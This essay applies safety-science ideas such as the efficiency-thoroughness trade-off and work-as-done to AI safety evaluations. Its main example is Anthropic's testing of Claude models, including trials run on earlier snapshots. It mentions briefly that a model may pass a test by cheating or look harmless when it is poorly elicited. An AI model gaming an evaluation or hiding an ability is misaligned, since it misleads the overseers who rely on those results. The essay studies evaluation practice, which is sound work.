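# Efficiency, thoroughness and actual working practice in AI safety evaluations

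## The efficiency-thoroughness trade-off and the gap between imagined and actual work

The efficiency-thoroughness trade-off is a principle from safety science, the study of how accidents happen and how to prevent them. The psychologist Erik Hollnagel formulated it to explain why ordinary ways of working succeed nearly every time and occasionally end badly. He also helped to spread the related distinction between work-as-imagined (how people think a job goes, or should go) and work-as-done (how it goes under the conditions of the day). Both ideas developed around hospitals, aircraft and power stations, but they also apply to testing AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Testers have limited time, staff, computing power and access to the model, so they take shortcuts, which here means leaving out, reducing, reusing or delegating a step to save resources, whether or not a rule forbids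 it.

A case from Danish health care illustrates both ideas. Hounsgaard (2018), in *Understanding and using the ETTO principle*, follows the report of a CT scan for suspected cancer from the hospital to the patient's family doctor. The doctor is supposed to read the full text but in practice reads only the headings, because this has always worked and saves time for other patients and unexpected situations. The doctor also expects the heading to list everything that needs action, including incidental findings, which are things the scan showed that nobody was looking for. However, the hospital staff put only the main finding in the heading, following the procedure they agreed on.

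Each habit is sensible alone, because doctors can safely read only the headings if the headings are complete, and a hospital can safely write short headings if doctors read the whole report. When the two habits combine, an incidental finding can be correctly described in the report and never read. Safety researchers call such a weakness a latent hazard, meaning that it does no visible harm until other conditions combine with it. Hounsgaard found this one by mapping an ordinary workflow and reports no patient who came to harm, so the case shows how an accident could happen but not how often it does.

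### Hollnagel's principle

Hollnagel's book *The ETTO Principle* (2009) gives the full statement of the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, which is that people and organisations practically always have to trade the resources they spend on preparing an activity against those they spend on doing it. The idea is older than the book, as Vinson's *Failures and ETTO* (2006) quotes a web page of Hollnagel's about it.

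Efficiency, in Hollnagel's sense, means reaching a goal with as few resources as possible, where the result only has to be good enough for others to accept. Resources include time, money, materials, staff, mental effort and fatigue. Thoroughness means starting an activity only when one is confident that the necessary and sufficient conditions for it exist, so that it will achieve its objective without unwanted side effects. Nobody can confirm every condition, so in practice people choose how much to confirm before starting.

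Nobody can maximise efficiency and thoroughness at the same time, and no activity is likely to succeed without a minimum of each. The main reason is limited time. *The ETTO Principle* (Hollnagel, 2013), a set of slides that shares the book's title, contrasts "time to think" (recognising the situation, choosing, planning) with "time to do". If people spend too long thinking, they miss the moment to act and don't notice new events. If they spend too much of their time doing, they act on poor preparation, overlook preconditions and see the results they expected to see. When the organisation asks for output, people cut thoroughness until they reach the output goal, and when it asks for safety, they cut efficiency until they reach the safety goal.

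The book's first example is accident investigation. An investigator who has found one plausible cause can always look for others, so the investigator needs a way to decide when to stop. The opening chapter, *The Need to Understand Why Things Go Wrong*, calls this a stop rule. A thorough investigator continues until more work would improve the explanation only marginally, while an efficient one stops at the first explanation that is good enough, or when the time or money runs out. Most investigators leave their stop rule vague or never state it, so readers of the finished report may be unable to tell which kind of investigation produced it.

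Laziness explains only some of this. In *Resilience Engineering*, Baxter lists people's habit of doing whatever takes the least effort, along with scarce or uncertain time, pressure from colleagues, and organisations that announce "safety first" while expecting everyone to be ready on time. Baxter also lists the need to keep something in reserve for surprises, which was one of the family doctor's reasons too, so some shortcuts are themselves a kind of precaution.

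The trade-off also applies over time. In PSNet's interview *In Conversation With… Erik Hollnagel, PhD* (2019), Hollnagel reverses the principle, saying that people have to be thorough now to be efficient later. An hour of planning today saves time next month, but people notice the hour spent before they can see the time saved.

The best field evidence among these sources comes from British general practice. In *Efficiency and thoroughness trade-offs in high-volume organisational routines*, Grant and Guthrie (2017) used 1,787 hours of observation and 62 interviews to study how eight practices handled prescription requests made outside consultations. At a practice with about 2,000 requests a week, an experienced secretary could issue and amend a wide range of medicines with minimal oversight from doctors. At another, with about 700 a week, the receptionist could print only routine repeat prescriptions,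 and the doctors dealt with the rest. No practice maximised both speed and scrutiny, and the practices chose different stages at which to favour one over the other.

Workload alone did not determine how practices handled requests, though. A third practice also received about 2,000 requests a week and still reserved every non-routine one for a doctor. Grant and Guthrie report that thorough approaches, which needed more staff, were considered safer but were harder to keep up. This is a judgement about the routines rather than a count of errors.

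Hollnagel argues that when people assign blame after an accident, they tend to demand that the worker should have been both efficient and thorough, or, more exactly, thorough on the one occasion when hindsight shows that efficiency was the wrong choice. The 2013 slides even state that making this trade-off "is never wrong in itself". The sensible reading is that a bad outcome does not prove that the choice was bad, though it does not follow that every trade-off is a good one.

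### The rules people work by

Hollnagel collected the things people say, to colleagues or to themselves, when they trade thoroughness for time. Hounsgaard lists 17 such rules of thumb for work, which nobody writes into a manual. Six of them come up repeatedly in Hollnagel's cases.

The 2013 slides take an example from a 1931 textbook about a circular-saw operator whose rule was "It normally works". He pushed boards past the blade by hand instead of with the push stick provided, about twenty times a day for three months. After more than 1,500 cuts, he lost a thumb. His experience was evidence, but weaker than it felt, because a long run of good outcomes can rule out a large risk without ruling out a smaller one that is still serious. If the chance of injury had been 1 in 500 for each cut, a worker would still get through 1,500 cuts unhurt about one time in twenty.

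In busy air traffic control, a shortcut can be part of what keeps traffic moving, even if "doing it this way is much quicker" sounds like an excuse. Hollnagel timed a controller's message to an arriving aircraft at about 4.7 seconds in the standard wording and about 3.0 seconds in the clipped wording that controllers used. At peak times there were 50 arrivals an hour and about 14 transmissions for each, or 700 messages an hour. At 4.7 seconds each, the controllers' messages alone would fill about 55 minutes of every hour, leaving about five minutes for pilots to read back instructions.

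Patient Safety Solutions' review *ETTO's* (2009) retells a cancer case from the book that fits both "It must be ready in time" and "It looks like a Y, so it probably is a Y". A farmer diagnosed with stomach cancer wanted to start chemotherapy before the hay season. The oncologist, who saw 35 other patients on the day of the first visit, was about to leave for a two-week conference. They scheduled the treatment before the final pathology report was in. The report identified a lymphoma, a different cancer that needs different treatment. Nobody noticed the correct diagnosis, which was in small type on the second page, while the oncologist's own earlier diagnosis was in large type on the first. The patient received the wrong chemotherapy and died after five months.

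The remaining two rules concern other people: "It has been checked earlier by someone else" and "It will be checked later by someone else". The first is illustrated by a vintage sightseeing plane with unreliable fuel gauges, whose crew's policy was to measure the fuel in the tanks directly before flying. The main tanks usually held most of the fuel and the auxiliary tanks a reserve. One day the auxiliary tanks held most of it, which the briefing mentioned but did not stress. The pilot asked whether the technician had measured the main tanks, but needed to know how much fuel they held. The technician truthfully said yes, and the pilot took off. The engines failed, and the crew made a successful emergency landing. The second rule is illustrated by a trauma patient whose doctors all concentrated on a head injury, each assuming that a colleague was looking after the rest. They missed a dislocated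 hip, and the patient eventually needed a hip replacement.

When both rules operate on the same piece of work, it can go effectively unchecked. Suppose that 100 reports each contain something that needs action, and that two readers, working independently, would each catch 90 of them. Together they would miss about one. If the first reader skims because a second will look, and the second skims because the first has looked, they could miss all 100, even though the written procedure still shows two checks.

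Something similar happened at a later step in the handling of the Danish scan. The family doctor refers some patients to a specialist spine centre, whose physicians are supposed to assess the CT scan before admission. Normally they look only at the doctor's referral and the patient's age, because they have a target of assessing every referral on the day it arrives and they reason that the hospital and the family doctor have already checked the scan. Hounsgaard applies both rules to this step. Under the procedure, the family doctor reads the whole report and the spine centre examines the scan, but normally neither does. Each is correct that the procedure contains another check, but neither can see whether the other is relying on them.

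### Work-as-imagined and work-as-done

Hollnagel's other contrast, which has roots in French ergonomics of the 1950s, describes the gap between that procedure and that routine. Work-as-imagined is the set of assumptions, explicit or not, about how someone should do a job. Planners, designers, managers and investigators all need such assumptions. But in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, Hollnagel (2017) argues that nobody can prescribe work precisely, even in principle, because any prescription assumes known working conditions. It therefore also needs a "world-as-imagined", and the actual world often differs from it, as when the number of staff is wrong, a delivery is late, or a patient does not fit the form.

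The number of instructions adds to the problem. Hollnagel cites a study which found that emergency surgery on a broken hip involves about 75 clinical guidelines and policies. Staff who followed all of them exactly would get little surgery done, which is why "working to rule" is an effective form of industrial action.

Hollnagel distinguishes how people imagine their own work from how they imagine other people's. Someone whose morning plan goes wrong finds out by lunchtime and adjusts it, but someone who writes a procedure for a distant department may never find out that it doesn't work, because others carry it out elsewhere and later. The scan case involved no manager, although managers are usually blamed for such errors. The family doctor misunderstood how the hospital wrote headings, and the physicians at the spine centre misunderstood how the family doctor read them.

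Hollnagel advises treating the gap between written procedure and actual practice as a source of information, finding out what shapes the work, and keeping its variation within acceptable limits. Most people instead assume that the procedure is correct and the practice is a deviation from it. Hollnagel warns that this assumption makes every difference look like a fault and draws attention to differences in only one direction, so the adjustments that keep the work going are overlooked. Hollnagel does not recommend rewriting the procedure to match the practice either, because practice shifts with demands and resources.

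At the spine centre, the form for sorting referrals offered two categories, "Urgent" and "Normal". The six physicians who used it had added "Urgent +", "Urgent ++" and "Urgent +++", and sometimes walked over to tell the secretary that a case was urgent. Each believed that the other five followed the procedure and that nobody else needed an extra category. The plus signs were evidence that the form lacked at least one category and that the six colleagues had never discussed it. A manager who treated them as non-compliance would have removed them and lost that information.

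*The role of informal dimensions of safety in high-volume organisational routines* found the same pattern in how eight British general practices handled test results. Staff shared an understanding of how the routine should go, which was occasionally written down in a protocol, but they relied on informal knowledge, mostly learned on the job, to carry it out.

Work-as-done is not automatically right, however. Hollnagel's own slides describe ground crews who serve many airlines. Each airline has a different procedure for pushing an aircraft back from the gate, so the crews use a general procedure of their own, which usually works. On one occasion, a driver began to push while the pilots were still waiting for the instruction to release the parking brakes. The driver felt resistance and applied more power, and the nose landing gear collapsed.

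### Safety-I and Safety-II

Hollnagel built these observations into a broader argument about what safety is. In *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a white paper on health care, Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) use the term Safety-I for the view that safety means having as few things as possible go wrong. On this view, a system either works, because people follow the plan, or fails, because a human or technical component malfunctions. Safety management therefore consists of "find and fix", which means looking for the malfunction, tracing its cause, and then removing the cause or putting a barrier in its way. Safety-I treats people mainly as a hazard because they are the most variable component.

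Safety-II is the view that safety means that as many things as possible go right. The white paper illustrates this with a hypothetical failure probability of 1 in 10,000. Things would then go right 9,999 times out of 10,000, and an organisation that studied only its failures would ignore nearly everything it does. In hospitals, the white paper puts the rate of harm to patients at between a few per cent and 10 per cent, depending on who is counting and how. Even at the highest rate, nine in ten admissions pass without harm, and hardly anyone investigates why.

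Another problem with defining safety as the absence of accidents is that a perfectly safe organisation has nothing to measure, so its safety staff will struggle to prove that their work achieves anything or deserves continued funding.

The more contentious claim is that success and failure have the same source. Hollnagel and colleagues argue that things go right because people adjust their work to fit the conditions. Because time and information are short, these adjustments are both necessary and approximate, and occasionally they combine badly. On this account, no separate process called error produces the bad outcomes, and an investigator should first ask how the work usually succeeds.

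The ratio of 9,999 to 1 does not establish this, since it would be the same if the single failure came from a broken part. Cases such as the scan are better support, because the family doctor does exactly the same thing whether or not something important lies below the heading. If one habit produces both the successes and the failures, nobody can remove the failures by banning the habit without also losing whatever it was achieving.

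Hollnagel and colleagues want to combine the two views and keep many of the existing methods. In *Safety III* (2020), the engineer Nancy Leveson objects that what they call Safety-I bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years.

### What an AI safety evaluation consists of

A safety evaluation is a structured test of what dangerous things an AI model can do or tends to do. Evaluators might test whether the model can break into a computer network (an ability) or whether it will deceive its user to finish a task (a tendency). Either the company that developed the model or an outside body may run the test.

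Testers first write the tasks and usually put the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should keep its actions away from real systems. They also build a scaffold, or harness, which is the software that gives the model tools, memory and a way to act. The next step is elicitation, in which they try to draw out the model's full ability through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. If they do this badly, a capable model can look harmless.

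Next, the testers carry out the runs, each of which is one attempt by a model at one task. A model may fail a task nine times and solve it on the tenth, so somebody has to decide how many runs are enough, applying Hollnagel's stop rule again. A program, a person or another model then scores each run. Scores can mislead, so testers also read transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did. A transcript may show that the model failed only because a tool was broken, or that it passed by cheating.

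Several developers have policies that set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. At the end of an evaluation, the testers or their managers judge whether the model has reached one. Saturated tests help little with this judgment because models score too high on them for the results to distinguish between models or rule anything out. The developer then reports the tests and the release decision in a system card, a document published with the model. Most outsiders know the evaluation only from that document and have to imagine the work behind it.

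## When a shortcut is skill and when it is a hidden hazard

Some safety researchers think shortcuts are usually skilled adjustments without which most work would stop, while others think they are usually latent hazards. Both groups are often describing the same act, such as a family doctor's habit of reading only the headings of scan reports. The disagreement matters in practice because a manager who discovers a shortcut has to decide whether to learn from it or stop it.

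French safety specialists distinguish rule-based safety (*sécurité réglée*), which comes from careful design and compliance with procedures, from managed safety (*sécurité gérée*), which comes from experienced people on the spot who can handle the unexpected. FonCSI, a French foundation for industrial safety, held a two-day seminar in 2022 on how to combine them.

### The case for adaptation

Hollnagel expects shortcuts mainly because nobody can write a procedure that fits every situation. Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, supports this with cases from aviation and firefighting, and contrasts two models of procedures. In the first, a procedure is the best thought-out and therefore safest way to do a job, so an organisation becomes safer by teaching people its procedures and making sure they follow them. In the second, a procedure is one resource among several.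 It cannot specify every circumstance in which it applies, and safety comes from people's skill in judging when and how to adapt it.

Dekker's main example of the second model is the maintenance of airliners between flights. A mechanic may lack the right tool or part, or may have half an hour to deal with a long list of problems before the next departure. Mechanics therefore improvise, teach one another how, and keep unofficial notes. When a mechanic signs off a job, the supervisor takes the signature to mean that the mechanic followed the procedures, while the mechanic takes it to mean that the job got done despite the conditions. Managers value the mechanics who are best at getting jobs done in these conditions, without acknowledging how they do it.

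After an accident, investigators can nearly always find a broken rule. One study for an aircraft manufacturer found that pilots' deviation from basic procedure was a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. Dekker replies that uneventful flights may contain just as many deviations, so a study that looks only at accidents cannot show that deviations cause them. Some very safe work has hardly any written procedures. When the US Navy introduced heavier and more capable aircraft, carrier crews had no written guidance on fitting them into existing routines and had to work it out at sea, yet carriers have a remarkable safety record. People can also die because they follow a rule. In the Mann Gulch wildfire of 1949, the firefighters who died were the ones who obeyed the standing instruction to carry their tools everywhere.

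Adaptation can still be dangerous. Dekker describes a double bind, using the 1998 crash of an airliner near Halifax, Nova Scotia. When smoke appeared in the cockpit, the co-pilot wanted to descend quickly and dump fuel early, but the captain insisted on working through the checklists for smoke and fire. The fire spread, the aircraft became uncontrollable, and all 229 people on board died. But the crew could not have known how badly damaged the aircraft was or whether a hurried landing would work. In such a situation, people who keep to the rules may be too rigid, and people who depart from them may make things worse. If it ends badly, others will blame them for not doing the opposite. Dekker argues that pressure to comply adds to the problem, because people then wait for more evidence before they adapt, and they may not have time.

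### The case for a hidden hazard

The best-known version of the opposing view comes from the psychologist James Reason, who distinguished front-line workers' mistakes from latent conditions, weaknesses that designers, managers and rule-writers leave behind, sometimes years earlier. In Reason's Swiss cheese model, an organisation's defences are like slices of cheese with holes in them, and an accident happens when the holes line up.

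Critics have called this model simplistic and too general. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020) answers them and concludes that the model remains relevant, partly because high-risk industries have kept using it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, raises the more specific problem that the model treats failures as random. If one cause widens all the holes at once, they will line up far more often than they would by chance.

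The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen had already described such a cause in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictures work as taking place within three boundaries, beyond which the organisation goes bankrupt, the workload becomes unbearable, or the work is no longer safe. People constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of gas molecules. But managers steadily push for lower costs to avoid bankruptcy, and workers steadily look for ways to reduce effort to avoid overload. Both pressures move the work towards the safety boundary. Safety campaigns counteract them only for as long as somebody keeps the campaigns going.

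Rasmussen explains why people often don't notice that they are approaching the boundary. Hazardous industries use several defences so that no single lapse causes an accident, but this also means that a lapse in one defence has no immediate visible effect. How far one person can safely relax precautions then depends on which ones people elsewhere have already relaxed, and nobody knows about all of them. Suppose a plant has three independent defences that each fail once in 100 demands, so that all three fail together once in a million. If cost pressure gradually makes each fail once in ten, all three will fail together once in 1,000. An accident is then a thousand times more likely, but 999 demands out of 1,000 still pass without one.

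Rasmussen's main illustration is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people had made decisions about truck loading, passenger numbers, added equipment, the ship's transfer to the Zeebrugge route and the timetable, each trying to save money or time in their own area. Together, their decisions made the ship less stable, changed the docking procedure and put the crew under time pressure, so that a single human act could start the accident. Rasmussen thinks that if somebody had prevented that act, another would very likely have started an accident later.

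Rasmussen draws this pattern from court reports on Zeebrugge and other disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl. This evidence has the weakness Dekker identified in studies of broken rules, because it omits organisations that drifted just as far but had no accident. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that is built on Rasmussen's account and reproduces the drift. The simulation shows that the pressures Rasmussen described are enough to produce drift in a model, but not how often it happens in real workplaces.

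Dekker accepts that drift happens and explains why it is hard to see from inside. Designers write many rules for the worst case, so on most days those rules look excessive. People can easily measure punctuality and cost, but not how much safety they have given up for them. Each time a small departure from the rules succeeds, it becomes normal, so the next one also looks small. Both camps expect people to depart from procedures for good local reasons, and expect most departures to end well. They disagree about how far those good outcomes can be trusted as evidence of safety.

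### Objections to Safety-II

Leveson's charge that Safety-I is a straw man matters to this dispute because Hollnagel's case for adaptation gets much of its appeal from the contrast with Safety-I. Hollnagel says that ordinary accident analysis and risk assessment assume designers have foreseen everything that can go wrong. Leveson replies that in 40 years of safety engineering she has never met an engineer who believed this, and that engineers call what they expect to miss "unknown unknowns". People also act before accidents happen. Hospitals, as Leveson points out in a later version of the paper, practice infection control before patients fall ill.

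Hollnagel coined the label "Safety-I". Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, notes that hardly anyone outside the Safety-II community uses it, so only one side of the debate identifies with its label. The best reply comes from Provan, Woods, Dekker and colleagues (2020), who support Safety-II. In *Safety II professionals*, they cite a survey of 5,495 safety professionals in 12 countries, which identified 22 tasks that most respondents in every country performed, including checking compliance, writing procedures and investigating accidents. So something like Safety-I does exist as a daily job. But the list also includes assessing workplace risks, which is an attempt to prevent accidents, and Leveson insists that workplace safety and the engineering of safe products are almost entirely different fields. Hollnagel's description seems to fit a good deal of compliance work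 but to be unfair to safety engineering.

Leveson's objection to the phrase "things go right" is more serious for anyone who wants to apply Safety-II to AI evaluation. A chemical plant can meet its daily quota while polluting its surroundings, so more things going right need not mean fewer going wrong. Likewise, an evaluation can finish on schedule, produce clean scores and satisfy its readers, but still miss a dangerous ability. Studying how evaluations usually succeed would teach little about safety if "succeed" only meant delivering a report.

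Leveson's view of shortcuts is closer to Hollnagel's than her tone suggests. She writes that people usually vary how they work for good reasons, and that designers should make the whole system safe even when they do. Variation becomes a safety concern only when it crosses a safe boundary. She also disputes the idea that safety must compete with productivity, since accidents are expensive and people who are not afraid of causing one can work faster. This is a useful corrective to the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, because some precautions don't reduce productivity in the long run, but it does not help a team with an immediate deadline.

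The other major objection is that Safety-II lacks evidence. Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues (2022), in *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare*, are sympathetic to the idea but find few studies that used it to develop, test and evaluate an improvement. Much of the research uses Hollnagel's functional resonance analysis method, which maps how the steps of a job affect one another. The maps often describe the work well, but researchers have struggled to show that the work then improved. Hollnagel's guide to the method recommends "dampening" variation that gets out of control, but it is unclear how to do so without falling back on rules and barriers. Counting accidents is also an awkward way to judge Safety-II, which was meant to replace that measure.

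Supporters of Safety-II can answer that the compliance approach is hardly better established. Provan and colleagues report no compelling evidence that safety professionals, who mostly enforce central plans, improve safety outcomes in their organisations. This is a fair objection to treating compliance as the proven option, but it gives no positive reason to prefer Safety-II.

Verhagen and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, with checklists and strict instructions for repeatable work and more freedom for work that varies. A specialised clinic that performs the same operation many times is an example of the first kind of work, and treating a patient with several interacting illnesses is an example of the second. When a case goes wrong, they want investigators to ask what was ordinary about it instead of what was extraordinary. In one of their examples, an experienced hospital secretary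 kept a personal checklist for patients who took blood thinners and were about to have surgery, although this was not formally part of the job. When a treatment plan departed from standard practice, the secretary phoned the doctor to ask whether that was deliberate. A compliance check would overlook this step because it was not in the written procedure.

### What an ethnography of prescribing found

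From 2011 to 2014, Grant and Guthrie studied how prescription requests were handled in eight general practices in Scotland and England that differed in size, location and the wealth of their patients. Comparing organisations that do the same job is useful because arguments about adaptation and hazard often rest on a single striking case. A researcher trained in anthropology observed four of the practices over 24 months and the others for a week each, then interviewed doctors, nurses, managers and administrative staff.

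Hollnagel associates safety with thoroughness. Grant and Guthrie found that speed also protects patients, because late prescriptions delay treatment and checking routine requests takes doctors' time away from other patients. Practices where doctors handled every unusual request themselves risked these delays. Where receptionists handled more, the system depended on them recognising requests that were not routine. Grant and Guthrie judged this dependence the greater risk, but most of the practices that accepted it had little choice because their patients made so many requests.

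The secretary with the most freedom in the study shows how hard it can be to classify a shortcut as skill or a hazard. She changed one patient's supply of painkillers from 300 tablets to 224 so that all of the patient's prescriptions would fall due together. In another case, doctors had approved doubling a nursing-home patient's dementia medicine from 10 mg to 20 mg, and she temporarily delayed the change because she thought out-of-step requests would cause confusion. Her colleagues trusted her because she had known the patients and their medicines for years, but a stranger reading the record would also be right to see a secretary delaying a dose that doctors had approved.

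The study also found checks that depended on one another. In most practices, one duty doctor signed the routine repeat prescriptions, often for patients the doctor did not know, and so relied on the receptionist's earlier judgment that the prescriptions were routine. A doctor at one practice admitted that doctors would know the patients better if they signed only for their own, but said that patients would then wait longer.

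Grant and Guthrie did not count errors, so they cannot say which practice was safest. A count would have been possible. An earlier study they cite found errors in 4.9 per cent of prescription items in British general practice and severe errors in 0.2 per cent. If each request were for one item, a practice with 2,000 requests a week would make about 100 errors a week, four of them severe, which is enough over a year to compare routines. Grant and Guthrie recommend combining observation like theirs with error data.

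### Whether evaluators can learn from experience

Like mechanics and receptionists, people who test AI models are short of time, have instructions that do not cover every case, and become good at getting the job done anyway. But trusting their adjustments also means assuming that experience has taught them which ones are safe.

Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied the skill of firefighters and other experts, examined when expert intuition can be trusted in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They had expected to disagree, but concluded that intuition becomes reliable only if the environment is regular enough to offer usable cues and people get good enough feedback to learn them. A fire commander can learn the signs that a building is about to collapse, but someone who picks shares has much less to learn from, no matter how long their career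 or how confident they are.

Evaluators looking for dangerous abilities often get poor feedback on their most important kind of error, which is missing an ability the model has. The developer then carries on as if the ability did not exist, and the evaluator finds out only if somebody else discovers it, recognises it and reports it. By then the developer may have replaced the model. A developer that stands to lose money from a delayed release has a strong reason to recheck an alarming result, but much less reason to recheck a reassuring one. Evaluators are therefore likely to hear more about the dangers they overstated than about those they missed.

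A clean record can be misleading if most misses are never discovered. Suppose an evaluator carries out 40 evaluations using a shortcut that causes a dangerous ability to be missed in one evaluation out of ten. If every miss came to light, the chance of a clean record would be about 1.5 per cent, so a clean record would be good evidence that the shortcut's true miss rate was lower than one in ten. If only one miss in ten came to light, the chance would be about 67 per cent. Two in three such evaluators could then truthfully say that they had never heard of a problem, although on average each would have missed about four dangerous abilities. "It normally works" may therefore mean only that nobody has discovered the misses. Leveson makes the same point about engineering, where people who see no losses conclude that the risk has fallen, although only their perception of it has.

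Safety work can also fail to find problems because of its design. The safety researchers Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for an activity that makes people more confident that something is safe but could not reveal that it isn't. One example is a review that would have reached the same conclusion whatever the facts. Kroll and colleagues make a similar accusation against AI companies, calling some of their audits and documentation "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals". They base this judgment on past disasters and do not measure how many AI audits it fits.

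In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. They classified 170 of them (81 per cent) as testing only for known types of risk with triggers chosen in advance. Only two looked for unanticipated risks. A benchmark of the usual kind can detect the problems its designers thought of, so it is not blind in Rae and Alexander's sense. But a good score can easily make readers confident about problems the benchmark could not have detected. The review covers published benchmarks on subjects such as bias and offensive language as well as dangerous abilities, so its percentages may not hold for the tests that developers run before a release.

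The analogy with stock-picking doesn't fit much of an evaluator's work, though, because some errors show quickly. If a task needs a missing file or has a wrong answer key, a capable model will fail something it should find easy, and a tester who opens the transcript can often see why within minutes. Testers who have dealt with hundreds of broken tasks have had regular cues and fast feedback, so their sense that a task "looks wrong" deserves respect. Some feedback on missed abilities also arrives after release, when users and outside researchers try things the testers did not.

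People notice a broken task only if its result surprises them. Testers investigate when a faulty tool makes a model fail an easy task, but when the same fault makes it fail a difficult and dangerous one, the failure looks like the result everyone hoped for. An evaluator can therefore become skilled at keeping tests running without learning to judge what they miss, and may not notice the limits of that skill.

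### Four questions about a shortcut

If good outcomes cannot settle whether a shortcut is skilled or hazardous, the four questions below, assembled from the literature discussed here, are one way to try to judge it. They are not an established test, and nobody has checked whether asking them reduces errors.

1. **Would a failure show, and how soon?** This follows from Rasmussen's point about multiple defences and from Kahneman and Klein's condition on feedback. If failures show within a day, people can try a shortcut, see what it costs and correct it. If failures might never show, a long record of success says little.

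2. **Is the check relied on independent?** People often accept a shortcut because another check stands behind it. The space shuttle *Challenger* had a second rubber seal in its booster rocket to back up the first. As Haavik recounts, both depended on the weather, and both failed during the launch. Two reviewers who read the same summary of a transcript have a similar weakness, since an error in the summary will mislead both.

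3. **Have conditions changed since the shortcut was accepted?** Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing, under business pressure, argued to regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX needed less scrutiny because it had worked well in a military tanker. The version in the MAX differed in important ways, and fatal accidents followed. Evaluators face this problem whenever they reuse a test, because the model they are testing is new even if everything else is the same.

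4. **Do those who rely on the result know of it?** The aircraft supervisor who reads a signature as proof of compliance does not know what the mechanic left out, and so cannot allow for it. Boeing's pilots did not know how the new subsystem differed either. Among the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 34 per cent stated which risks they did not cover.

The answers will often conflict. The secretary with the most freedom in Grant and Guthrie's study does well on the last question because the doctors had knowingly given her that freedom. She does less well on independence because doctors who signed large numbers of prescriptions relied partly on her judgment. Conditions had changed little while she held the job, but they would change when she left if her successor inherited her permission but not her knowledge. Whether anyone would notice a mistake depends on the medicine. A sensible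 manager might let her keep adjusting the number of tablets but ask that a doctor decide on any delay to a dose.

The four questions leave out how bad a failure would be, although safety engineers usually treat severity as half of risk. Aven (2022), in *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II*, finds that risk also gets only limited attention in the wider dispute between Hollnagel and Leveson. Severity affects how good the answers need to be. A shortcut that could at worst waste an afternoon may be acceptable even if its failures stay hidden for months, but one that could lead a developer to release a dangerous model needs good answers to all four questions.

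## Comparing an evaluation's written procedure with what was done

To ask those four questions about a shortcut, people first have to know that someone took it. Hounsgaard could map how a Danish hospital and a family doctor handled a scan report, but people who want to know how an AI developer tested a model mostly have to work from documents, most of which the developer wrote. They can still compare the written procedure with what was done, because developers tend to describe their procedure in one place and mention what their staff did in others, such as footnotes and lists of corrections.

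Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes enough about its written evaluation procedures and what it did in practice for an outsider to compare the two. This also makes it unusually easy to criticise, so the number of examples from Anthropic is not evidence that it takes more shortcuts than its competitors.

### The written procedure for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. One of the policy's capability thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Another was the ability to substantially help a state programme for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, Anthropic took the following steps before deciding that the model had crossed neither threshold.

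1. **Testing during training.** Testers evaluated several snapshots, which are copies of the model saved at different points in its training. Some had the usual safety training. Others were "helpful-only" versions without it, so that refusals would not hide an ability. Testers also evaluated the final release candidate. Different snapshots did best in different fields, so Anthropic counted the highest score that any of them achieved.
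2. **A report by specialists.** Teams for biology, cybersecurity and "Takeoff Intel", a newly formed group, tested for specific abilities and summarised what they found.
3. **Internal criticism.** A separate Alignment Stress Testing team reviewed the report and criticised it.
4. **Submission.** The report and the criticism went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy.
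5. **A final round.** Evidence continued to arrive from automated tests, outside assessors and trials with human participants. Anthropic consulted external experts on the final results, Takeoff Intel issued a final report, and the stress-testing team commented again. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then made the decision.

This is a fairly thorough version of work-as-imagined, with a second team whose job is to find fault with the first. How much protection the second team adds depends on whether it reads transcripts and raw scores or only the specialists' report.

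The same system card describes some of the work-as-done. Uplift trials measure how much a model helps people with a task by comparing attempts with and without it. In red teaming, experts try to get dangerous help out of the model. Both take longer than automated tests, so Anthropic ran them on a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot rather than on the released model. It then compared scores on automated tests and concluded that the earlier snapshot's abilities were comparable to the released model's. Staff also used Opus 4.6 itself to repair the evaluation software under time pressure.

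Testing an earlier snapshot seems a sensible adaptation, since the alternative is to delay a release for weeks or skip the trials. But it relies on comparing the snapshot with the final model, and four months later that comparison was weaker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one model released with different safeguards, again reports uplift trials on an earlier helpful-only version. The main text calls this version "representative". A footnote states that Anthropic did not directly compare it with the final model but expected the relevant abilities to be broadly similar.

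The expectation may well have been correct. But the shortcut was based on a measurement in February and on a judgment in June, and anyone who skipped the footnote would have thought the practice was the same. Two system cards are too few to establish drift in Rasmussen's sense, though an early step in such drift would look like this.

### How the procedure changed during 2026

Anthropic also changed the procedure itself, replacing the policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, less than three weeks after it released Opus 4.6. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy had committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that the overall risk depends on every leading developer, so a pause by one company might only let less careful developers take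 the lead.

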